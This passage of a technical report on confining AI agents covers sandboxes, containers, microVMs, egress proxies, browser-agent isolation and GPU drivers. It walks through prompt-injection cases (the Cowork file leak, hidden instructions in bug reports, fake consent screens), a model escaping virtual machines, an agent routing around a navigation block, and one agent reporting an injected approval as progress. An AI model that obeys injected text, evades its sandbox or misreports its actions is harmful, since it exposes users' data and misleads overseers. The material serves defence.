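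Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover its built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages, or most of the helper programs it starts. These follow Claude Code's permission rules instead, or run with the user's full authority. For example, a sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the built-in file-reading tool. A developer can put everything inside one boundary by running Claude Code itself in the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

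By default, a command that fails in Claude Code's sandbox can run again outside it. The model requests the retry, and depending on the settings, it can be approved by the user, auto mode's checker or an existing rule that allows the command. In one mode, the retry needs no approval. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click could therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. The kernel still enforces the sandbox's limits on every command inside it, but keeping a command inside can depend on the judgment of a person or model. A developer can keep every command in the sandbox by turning off these retries and removing any exceptions for particular commands.

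Permission prompts fell 84% after Anthropic added the sandbox. This is unsurprising because the sandbox's automatic mode replaces most approvals for commands inside the boundary. The drop doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, which depends on the settings. Data can still leave through an approved host, as it did in the Cowork attack.

### When a trusted program uses the agent's files

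Even a sandbox that works perfectly can let an agent cause harm later, because the agent has to write in the repository and programs outside the sandbox treat some files there as instructions. A developer might run the project's build script, or an editor might automatically run part of the project's code to analyse it. Git can also run programs named in a repository's settings, and some command prompts call Git every time they appear. If the agent has changed one of these files, the trusted program carries out the agent's instructions with the developer's full authority. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

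One remedy is to make the most dangerous files read-only for the agent. Codex and Zed protect the whole `.git` folder, which also prevents sandboxed commands from making a commit (saving a change to the project's history). Claude Code allows commits but protects Git's hooks and settings, along with editor settings, shell start-up files and the files that control Claude Code itself. No such list can be complete, because the repair agent must be able to edit source code and build files, which the developer will eventually run.

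The more general remedy is to treat everything the agent wrote as untrusted until someone has reviewed it. A developer can run builds, tests and the editor's analysis tools in a sandbox too, and turn off features that run project code automatically. Zed also recommends reviewing changes before committing them. After an unattended run on Linux, the review should include new files and folders, because Anthropic's runtime doesn't protect sensitive files that the session creates.

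Exceptions to the sandbox carry the same risk. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer may allow some Docker commands to run outside it. Like sbt, such a command may take its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit.

### The four requirements on each system

| Requirement | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only inside the repository | Seatbelt checks each write, including writes to new files | Bubblewrap makes other folders read-only; protection for files inside the repository may miss new ones | Restricted tokens with ACLs, or AppContainer; some versions change permissions on real files |
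| Sends no private data out | Seatbelt can block the network or force traffic through a proxy | An empty network namespace blocks the network; seccomp is needed for Unix sockets | The firewall can block a separate account or an AppContainer; OpenAI's fallback is only advisory |
| Leaves a complete record it cannot alter | Seatbelt keeps no complete record | Bubblewrap keeps no complete record | A separate account helps to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's |
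| Can always be stopped | The scaffolding has to track every process that the agent starts | A process namespace lets the kernel end all the processes together | A job object, which groups processes, can end them together |

On all three systems, the sandbox can keep the agent from altering a log stored outside its writable folders, but something else has to record the agent's actions. The sandboxed agent also shares a kernel with the developer's other programs, so a kernel flaw could let the agent escape. Running the agent in a virtual machine reduces this risk, as does gVisor, which handles most system calls in a separate program.

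A developer who runs the repair agent in Claude Code on Linux should change several defaults. They should turn on the sandbox, install the seccomp filter, turn off retries outside the sandbox, and set Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start. They should also block reads of the home folder, except for the repository and tools the agent needs, and limit network access to a fixed list of hosts. Some tests will then fail, such as those that use Docker or connect to a database outside the sandbox. Moving the agent and those services into one container or virtual machine is safer than letting the tests run unconfined.

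## Containers, virtual machines and network filters

A container or virtual machine gives the repair agent what looks like its own computer. The agent can install packages, start a database and run tests that would fail in a process sandbox. The developer's files stay outside unless someone shares them. The options differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls and how much code separates the agent from the host machine.

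### Containers and the shared kernel

On Linux, a container is a group of processes with their own namespaces, a kernel feature that bubblewrap also uses. These processes make system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can give code in the container control of the host. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide for customers who run containers on Google's servers, adds that container management software often has high privileges, so a flaw in it is also dangerous.

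How much a container restricts an agent depends on its settings. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks only about 44 system calls. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* shows a stricter configuration that runs the agent under an ordinary account, removes special kernel privileges, makes the system files read-only, cuts off the network, and limits memory and the number of processes. The guide calls a container's isolation "setup dependent" and rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the developer sets them up correctly.

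### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go, a memory-safe language, and it handles system calls itself. For example, when a program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request.

Some requests do need the host. To open a file, the Sentry normally uses a helper process called the Gofer, which manages the container's files. The Sentry never passes a program's system call directly to the host. It makes its own calls from a short list, and Linux's sandboxing features block any others. An attacker therefore usually has to break through the Sentry and then the Linux restrictions around it. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts an attack as an escape only if it gets through both layers.

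The slowdown depends on what the program does. Pure calculation runs at almost full speed because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. Simple system calls take about twice as long, according to Anthropic, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Test suites often open and close many files. If the repair agent's tests spend 5% of their time on this, a tenfold slowdown of that work makes the whole run 45% longer, and a 200-fold slowdown makes it about eleven times as long. Developers will get a better estimate by measuring their own code than from the benchmarks in gVisor's *Performance Guide*, because most of those benchmarks use the slowest way of intercepting system calls, which the project no longer recommends for most purposes.

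The Sentry also limits compatibility, because it has to reimplement every kernel feature that programs use, and its developers deliberately leave out specialised ones. Most Linux software works, but a test that depends on an unusual feature may fail.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's, and a program called a virtual machine monitor imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. On Linux hosts, this program usually relies on KVM, the part of the host's kernel that controls the processor's virtualisation features. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must exploit another flaw, for example in the monitor, KVM or the processor.

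QEMU, a widely used monitor, can imitate a large range of hardware, including USB, video and audio devices. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud business AWS built for short jobs on shared servers, omits nearly all of it. It originally provided only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Virtual machines reduced in this way are called microVMs. Colyer (2020), in *Firecracker*, puts the program at about 50,000 lines of Rust. It is small partly because it leaves disk access, scheduling and memory management to the host's Linux kernel, which remains in the trusted computing base. A companion program, the jailer, confines Firecracker itself in case an attacker gets out of the guest.

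Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, not counting the guest's own memory. AWS measured the start-up time on a physical server with a minimal kernel. Google's microVMs, which use different software, take one to two seconds to start, and each adds 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a virtual processor. A hundred of them would take up 25 virtual processors and almost 13 GiB of memory before doing any work. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, a page from the hosting company Fly.io, lists a start-up time in seconds and an overhead of hundreds of megabytes for a conventional virtual machine.

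| | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Main code that must be correct | Start-up time | Memory overhead | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | The host's | Host kernel, container software | About 0.2 s | Low | Almost all Linux software |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Sentry, Gofer, and the host functions they use | Under 0.2 s | Low, grows with use | Most Linux software |
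| Firecracker | The guest's | Firecracker, KVM, the rest of the host kernel | Under 0.125 s | Under 5 MiB, plus the guest's own memory | Linux software that needs few devices |
| Google's microVMs | The guest's | The monitor and the host kernel | 1–2 s | 130 MiB | Linux software; needs a server that supports nested virtualisation |
| Conventional virtual machine | The guest's | QEMU or another monitor, the host kernel | Seconds | Hundreds of MB | Most operating systems and devices |

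Nested virtualisation means running one virtual machine inside another. Google's microVMs need it because most cloud servers are already virtual machines. The microVMs also don't support GPUs, so the repair agent would have to train its model elsewhere.

Whether a virtual machine or gVisor is safer for a given agent depends on which devices and host functions each exposes. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the programs supporting a virtual machine often aren't sandboxed themselves. gVisor's developers stand to benefit from this argument, but Anthropic also says in its deployment guide that a virtual machine's security depends heavily on its hypervisor and device code.

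### How Anthropic moved part of Cowork out of its virtual machine

Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in its chat product, claude.ai. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, so the user's computer is not at risk, and Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers' sessions separate. The disadvantage is that the agent can't work directly on the user's files, and its own files last only for the session.

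Cowork needs those files, and many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users' approval. It put the first version of Cowork entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete.

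The agent's loop also ran inside. Unlike Claude Code, this design had no outside process that could run a command unconfined, so even a persuasive prompt could not lead to an unconfined command.

With this design, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host, so Claude can now respond and help diagnose the fault. It also moved local MCP servers, programs that give the agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine, where they were harder to audit and updates could break them. Some also needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

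According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the host now handles web fetches and file reads and writes in connected folders, as well as the conversation, and Cowork's own permission system enforces the limits. Shell commands and code that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine can't start, those commands and code return an error, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands unconfined when its sandbox is unavailable.

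Anthropic says the change had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is fair for shell commands, but the change matters more for the file tools. In the first version, a bug in those tools could affect only the folders attached to the virtual machine, whereas a similar bug could now expose anything the user's account can read. The trusted computing base for file access therefore now includes Cowork's application code. This is a concern because Anthropic reports that hypervisors and system-call filters have held up across its products while its custom code has failed. Local MCP servers also run with the user's authority, like any other installed program, although a company's administrators can turn them off.

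### How an egress filter works

The most reliable way to filter an agent's outbound traffic is to start by giving the agent no network connection. The developer can start a container without a network, or a microVM without an outside network interface, and leave a single channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy forwards only requests to approved destinations, as the one in Claude Code's sandbox does, and can also log them.

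Encryption limits what the proxy can check. A simple proxy receives the name of the destination but not the contents of an ordinary encrypted web connection, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. The name comes from the program inside the sandbox, which may be able to give an approved name and reach a different site. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy becomes a valuable target because it handles every password and private file in transit.

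A narrower tool can avoid this complexity. For example, a developer could let the repair agent push its fix through a Git tool that runs outside the sandbox, adds the password and contacts only the project's server.

The filter also has to cover addresses inside the cloud provider's own network. For example, Google Cloud's metadata service can give programs details of the customer's project. Google Cloud blocks this service for gVisor sandboxes but not for microVMs, so customers who choose microVMs have to block it themselves.

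### What an approved domain permits

In the Cowork leak, the malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used that key to upload the user's other files to that account. Anthropic had approved connections to `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs that address to use the model, but this also allowed file uploads to anyone's Anthropic account.

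The repair agent has the same problem. If a developer approves a code-hosting site so that the agent can fetch packages, the agent may also be able to post public comments or create a repository there. Withholding the developer's password doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can supply a different one, as in the Cowork case.

Anthropic added a second proxy that decrypts traffic to the company's service so that it can accept only requests with the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Those servers can't do the token check, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program.

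The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so code that gained administrator rights in the guest might be able to alter or bypass it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* inspected the guest's disk image and logs. It found a service running with those rights, found no firewall rules, and concluded that the virtual machine's outer boundary provided most of the protection. Anthropic says it keeps the protections inside the guest minimal for that reason. For outgoing data, however, a proxy on the host would be harder to tamper with, and Anthropic's deployment guide recommends that arrangement to developers.

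Other companies' filters have failed in similar ways. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an October 2026 flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let an agent leak data through an approved server, and that Vercel had no patch ready.

### When the user delivers the attack

In the Cowork leak, the instructions came from a file, and a model can learn to distrust files. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the instructions came from the user, and Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

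Anthropic considers file and network limits the only defences that hold in such a case. A checker could also apply a fixed rule that credentials must never leave the machine, even if the user asks. This rule would probably have stopped some of the 24 runs, but a checker built on a language model could not guarantee that it would enforce the rule every time.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone noticed that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so it could detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

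### Defences against escape from a virtual machine

These limits assume that the agent can't break out of its environment. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, August 2026) reported that a cyber-capable model tested by the security company Trail of Bits had escaped from a standard virtual machine three times. Dinaburg had told the model to escape. Nobody running the repair agent would tell it to do that, but an attacker could. The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain such a model.

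One response is to expose fewer virtual devices, as Firecracker does. The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the host, and Dinaburg thinks it might have succeeded with more time. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error, reported by Anthropic, that could let an administrator in the guest crash Firecracker or, under additional conditions, run code on the host. The error was in an optional method of connecting devices and didn't affect users who had kept the default, which is further evidence for small designs. Developers who need a conventional virtual machine can still remove the display, sound and any other device that the agent doesn't use. In a comment on Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a reader relays a QEMU maintainer's remark that one feature with a newly found bug was needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003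 and should be retired.

A small monitor doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel beneath it, so fast patching matters as well. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* describes a KVM flaw, disclosed in July 2026, that could let a guest crash its host and perhaps take it over. The flaw affected all Ubuntu releases. The fix belongs in the host's kernel, so updating the guest doesn't help, and cloud customers depend on their provider to install it. The flaw was in nested virtualisation, which Google's microVMs require. Developers who don't need nested virtualisation can turn it off.

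Even the extra layer around a virtual machine monitor can have bugs. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a link-following flaw in Firecracker's jailer that could overwrite files on the host. Developers therefore have to update all of these programs, including those they installed for extra protection.

Separate hardware limits the damage if these other controls fail. If an agent escapes its sandbox on a dedicated computer, the host contains none of the developer's files or passwords. The agent also can't use processor side channels to spy on the developer's other programs, which gVisor doesn't generally prevent and virtual machines may not prevent either. But the computer still needs a network filter, preferably on another device, or the agent could attack other machines in the office. Developers can also rent the hardware. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes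 sessions that run on Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's machine, which leaves Anthropic to protect its servers and other customers.

The easiest defence is to keep valuable things out of the agent's reach. Developers often leave passwords in project files such as `.env` and `.npmrc`. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests copying only the source files that the agent needs. It also describes a file system that stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so the developer can inspect them before applying them to the project. Services that the agent can contact need the same care. A test database should contain invented records and have its own password, because an agent with access to a real database can reach valuable data without escaping its container or virtual machine.

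Dinaburg also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment for each use. Time limits matter because a search for new flaws can take hours. Reinstalling a project's packages for every bug report would be slow, but microVMs and gVisor can save a running environment and restore it later. For the repair agent, the developer should save the environment after installing the packages and before the agent reads its first bug report.

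## Agents that operate a web browser

The repair agent may need a browser to read a library's documentation, search for an error message or use a bug tracker that has no other interface. A browser's protections isolate websites from the computer and from each other, but they are designed for a user who decides what to do on each site. An agent makes many of these decisions itself, partly based on what the sites contain.

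### How browsers keep sites apart

An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as https), a host name and a port. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read pages or stored data from another. If someone has a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site's scripts can't read the bank balance. The policy also covers frames, which are pages (such as advertisements) embedded in other pages.

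Site isolation adds a second barrier by running different sites in different operating-system processes. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how browsers moved from one process for everything to one per tab, and later to separate processes for sites and frames. A script that exploits a bug in the JavaScript engine can then read only its own site's data from memory. This separates sites more strongly than V8 isolates in one process can.

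The same-origin policy mainly restricts a web page from reading data from other sites. A malicious page can still make the browser send a request to another site, and the browser may attach the user's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep the user logged in. Websites guard against this by accepting only requests that come from their own forms.

### How an agent connects them again

An agent can read a page on one origin and then act on another, so it can carry information across a boundary that scripts can't cross. If it uses the developer's logged-in browser, every site treats its requests as the developer's own.

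*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, in a task much like the repair agent's. The user asked Operator to investigate a bug report on GitHub. The report contained hidden instructions to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to an attacker's site. The attack did not require a script to break the same-origin policy, because the agent opened each page as a person would.

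The defence against forged requests doesn't help either, because the agent fills in the website's genuine form. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the open-source framework browser-use. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about billing exports. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an unfinished access review was blocking the work and linked to a consent screen on another origin. The agent followed the link and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

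Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs sent a request for that action. The test service didn't ask for a password or a second confirmation, either of which might have stopped some of these attacks on a real site.

Hossen also told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 had succeeded on an earlier set of test pages, which labelled the parties and used standard technical terms for granting access. A developer who tested only on those earlier pages would have overestimated the protection the instruction gives.

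Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. This would have stopped the Operator attack. But when the repair agent works on a code-hosting site, the policy often can't separate strangers' bug reports from the developer's private repositories, because they share one origin.

### Four ways to drive a browser

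The way an agent controls the browser determines what a safety control can check.

| Method | What a control can see | Where it can refuse an action | What the platform prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote debugging protocol | Page structure, network requests, screenshots | In the program that sends commands, or by pausing a request | Very little once a program has connected |
| Extension | Page structure and requests on permitted sites, screenshots | Before the extension's own clicks, or before a request leaves the browser | Running scripts on sites without permission or on the browser's own settings pages |
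| Agent built into the browser | Everything the browser handles, including the origin of each frame | Before content reaches the model, and before a click, navigation or request | Whatever the browser's maker chooses to block |
| Screenshots with mouse and keyboard | Pixels and the position of each click | Before each click or keystroke | On macOS, capturing the screen or controlling other applications without the user's permission |

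Playwright and similar tools usually drive Chrome through the DevTools Protocol, which Chrome's developers created for debugging. A control can use this protocol to pause each request and block it if necessary. But Playwright's usual method misses requests that a site's service worker (a background script) handles, so developers should block service workers. The protocol also has no permissions for individual sites. If the model can write its own Playwright scripts and connect them to the browser, it can bypass any control in the scaffolding. The control must then run in a separate program between the scripts and the browser, or in a network proxy.

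An extension needs permission for the sites it works on, though a general-purpose agent usually requests access to all sites. Chrome's current rules let an ordinary extension register lists of requests to block, but normally only an extension installed by an administrator can hold each request while its own code determines whether to allow it. Other extensions are also a risk. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's extension. A control built as an extension is only as reliable as the other extensions in the same profile, so an agent's browser should have as few extensions as possible.

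Browser makers can build the strongest controls because their code handles every frame, cookie and request. Other developers would have to maintain a modified browser to build the same controls.

Screenshots work with any application but give a safety control the least information. macOS requires the user's permission before a program can record the screen or control the mouse and keyboard, but that permission covers all ordinary applications and can't be limited to one website. Windows lets a program send clicks to most other windows without the user's permission, but not to windows of programs running with administrator rights. Screenshots do hide some secrets, such as passwords, which appear as dots on the screen but in full in the page structure. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that two of the agents they tested could read password fields.

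A network filter outside the browser can complement any of these methods. It is harder for the agent to bypass, but Meng and colleagues note that it is usually coarse and may affect other programs' traffic.

### Google's design for Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google protects the version of Gemini that can act in Chrome. A planning model reads pages and proposes actions. Google assumes that a malicious page can mislead this model, so it puts other checks around it.

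The first check limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The agent can read content from both, but it can click and type only on origins in the read-writable set. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including unrelated frames inside a permitted page. The planning model can't add an origin without the gating function's approval, and the gating function never receives untrusted page content.

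The repair agent could have read-only access to a documentation site and read-write access to the project's bug tracker. A malicious documentation page then couldn't make the agent open the developer's email. The agent could send private data only to the bug tracker, but it could still post that data there in a public comment.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject the action. It receives only a description of the action, so a web page can't inject instructions into it directly, but it also has less information about what a click will do. After a rejection the planning model tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

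Agents can also leak data by putting it in a web address, so Chrome uses a fixed rule to restrict the addresses the model writes to known public ones. Another classifier scans each page for injections while the planning model works.

Chrome's code can restrict every action to a set of origins, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new origin is relevant, and that model can make mistakes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that Google hasn't explained how it determines relevance or how well the method resists malicious input.

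Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Gemini read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome in early 2026.

### OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's extension

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026, including OpenAI's Atlas browser. In its ordinary mode, Atlas could answer questions about a page but didn't read frames, and it asked permission to switch to Agent Mode before typing anything. Agent Mode started logged out of the user's accounts, but the user could switch it to a logged-in state, which then stayed on.

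In Agent Mode, Atlas read frames from other origins and typed into pages. The researchers got it to copy data between an embedded frame and the surrounding page, in both directions. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt-injection attack. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. But it shows that the browser didn't keep the two origins apart, so the main defence was the model's resistance to prompt injection.

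Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension can access every site by default. It was the only agent in the study that could run its own JavaScript in web pages, even inside frames from other origins. It refused to follow instructions on a page when Roesner and Kohlbrenner made a simple attempt to get it to do so, but they still advise particular caution with it because a successful prompt injection could do more damage.

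Anthropic relies more on classifiers than Google's published design does. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan web content for injections and warn Claude about suspicious text. Unless the user turns this off, a classifier also now approves or blocks each action the extension takes, using the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode.

Claude in Chrome also has some fixed limits. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension blocks certain categories of site, asks before opening financial sites, and requires confirmation for some actions, such as downloading a file. A company's administrators can restrict it to a list of approved sites.

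The classifier that checks actions has access to the latest screenshot, whereas Chrome's critic gets no page content. The screenshot may help the classifier identify what a button does, but it can also contain an attacker's text, so one malicious page might mislead both Claude and the classifier.

### How often injections succeed

The most recent browser figures come mainly from Anthropic. Its current test uses attacks from professional testers and counts only attacks that reached the model.

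| Test | Model | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current browser test, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Same test | Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Same test | Claude Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |
| Browser test in Opus 5's system card | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |
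| Gray Swan's general injection test | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the last two results. The Gray Swan test isn't specific to browsers.

These rates are far lower than those of a year earlier, but the tests changed in between, so the figures don't form a single trend. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that when Anthropic began its pilot in August 2025, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was hijacked in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

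The title of The Decoder's article is too optimistic. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They aren't, because attackers look for whatever the test left out. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in Anthropic's original test, which the company then retired as too easy, but 3.8% of the stronger attacks succeeded without safeguards.

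A low success rate can still matter when an attacker gets many tries. If each attack has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 95%, and a comment on a popular bug tracker could reach 1,000 agents. Anthropic says all the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios, so the typical damage may be small.

Developers can't apply these figures to other software because Anthropic's safeguards belong to its own products. Hossen's agents, which ran in an open-source framework without those safeguards, failed every time. The figures may also differ for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Other companies have published less that can be compared.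 VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only injections that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services.

### Why "confirm before purchase" is hard to enforce

Parker says Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message. The wording is cautious because a browser has no single "buy" operation. If a control receives only "click at position (246, 1023)", the click could place an order, close a window or do nothing. A different button may be at that position on another site or a smaller screen, and the page can change between the check and the click.

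*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a semantic gap, in which people state a rule at one level and the software has to enforce it at another. Blocking particular commands doesn't close the gap. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to a site, the agent got there by searching for it and clicking on the result.

The ceLLMate system checks network requests instead. However the agent triggers a purchase, the browser has to send the shop an order request with a recognisable address and type. The website's developers publish a list that matches such requests to actions, such as "view cart" and "place order". The user's task then determines which actions the agent may take. For the repair agent, the rules could allow commenting on a bug report but block adding a login key to the developer's account.

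Spending limits show how much detail such a rule needs. Suppose the agent may spend up to $50 on Amazon:

- The order request doesn't contain the total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page and remember it.
- The total on the page can be out of date if the agent has just changed a quantity. ceLLMate slows the agent down so that the page can catch up.
- The agent could place two orders of $49, so the rule also has to count orders.

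ceLLMate blocked the injection attacks in a benchmark called WASP and added between 7.25% and 15% to response times. But it depends on accurate lists from website developers, and an action missing from a list gets no extra protection. It also doesn't track where data came from, so an approved comment could still contain private source code.

The website is better placed to check the agent's requests. Hossen's second defence gives the website a list, fixed before the agent starts, of exactly what the user's task authorises. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the website rejected every one. It also accepted all 73 requests that the user had authorised. In one variation, the user had approved access to a different account from the one on the page. Haiku submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the website refused it each time.

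Few developers can use this today, because the service has to support it. The method also requires specific instructions. A request to "complete any pending setup tasks" doesn't name an address for billing events, so the service would reject even a legitimate address.

When a person has to confirm an action, the prompt should show the recipient and amount from the actual request, because the agent's description isn't reliable enough. After one of Hossen's attacks, GPT-5.5 reported to the user, as progress, that it had verified and approved the access. For purchases, a payment card with a low limit is a simple backup, because the bank enforces the limit whatever the agent clicks.

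### Local services that trust the whole machine

Web pages can also attack programs on the agent's own computer. Many developer tools run a local server and accept any connection from the same machine. Browsers let a page open a WebSocket (a two-way connection) to another origin and leave the server to check who is connecting.

In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, its prototype tool for building agents. One of the tool's services was meant to accept connections only from the same machine, but it didn't require a login and would start any program the caller named. If an agent's browser on that machine opened a malicious page, the page's script could use the service to run commands under the developer's account. Opening the page was enough, even if the model followed no instructions on it, so a better-trained model would not have fixed the problem.

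The developers fixed the flaw by requiring the normal login and storing the details of the program on the server in advance. The connection now supplies only an identifier, and the service rejects unknown ones. The flaw never appeared in a published package, so it affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from its development code during a short period.

Microsoft recommends that local services authenticate every caller and start only approved programs. It also advises running the agent's browser under a different user account, or in a container or virtual machine. A separate account alone may not be enough, because a process can usually connect to a local server running under another account. A container or virtual machine with its own network is safer if it can't reach the host's services.

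Chrome's debugging port is a local service too. It has no password, so any program that can connect to it can control the browser and use its logged-in accounts. Developers can avoid opening the port by having the scaffolding start the browser and communicate with it through a private pipe.

### Choosing a browser profile for the repair agent

A browser profile holds cookies, saved passwords and extensions. Using the developer's own profile is convenient because the agent can immediately open private bug trackers and internal documentation. But an attacker who injects instructions into the agent's input can then reach every account the developer is logged in to, including email and cloud services. Screenshots can also copy whatever is on the pages the agent opens into its conversation.

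A fresh browser profile isn't logged in to any accounts the agent could misuse, and the scaffolding can delete the profile after each task, along with anything a malicious site stored there. But the agent can't open pages that require a login unless someone creates an account for it and manages the password. Some sites also make unfamiliar browsers solve puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors.

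A compromise is to give the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to a limited account, such as one that can read and comment on a single project. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts. However, profiles separate websites' data inside the browser and don't restrict other programs, so a test script that runs under the developer's operating system account may still be able to read the files of the developer's main profile.

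The repair agent mostly needs public documentation, so it should use a fresh browser profile in its container or virtual machine. It can get private bug reports through a narrow tool that keeps the password outside that environment. An egress filter should also cover the browser, but the agent could still paste private code into an approved search engine. To prevent this, a second agent with no access to the repository could do the browsing, receiving only a short question. The scaffolding can check that question for private code before passing it on.

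## GPU software: confining workloads and reading a model's internal states

The repair agent also trains a small model on a GPU. Its training code needs access to the GPU's driver, a large piece of privileged software that most sandboxes can't restrict in detail. The language model behind the agent runs on GPUs too, usually in a data centre. Whoever operates those GPUs can monitor the model's internal calculations as well as its text.

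### From a training script to the GPU

A PyTorch script uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on its GPUs. The CUDA libraries run inside the script's process. To reserve memory or set up a job, they send requests to NVIDIA's driver in the operating system's kernel, using the `ioctl` system call. The driver also sets up memory that the program and the GPU share, and most later communication goes through this memory without system calls.

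Safety software can intervene at only a few points. A check in the CUDA libraries wouldn't stop hostile code, which runs in the same process and can call the driver directly. The operating system's kernel can deny a program all access to the GPU. If it grants access, a seccomp filter can check the number that identifies each request but not the request's details, which are stored in memory the filter can't read. Neither control reveals whether the GPU is training a model or guessing passwords.

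The driver's kernel code runs with the kernel's full authority, so a serious flaw in it could give the agent control of the host. The GPU's firmware also has to be correct. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its current Linux kernel modules but not of the firmware, so outsiders can inspect only part of the code they have to trust. Even the published part is too large for the complete analysis that Anderson's panel wanted.

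### Options for isolating GPU code

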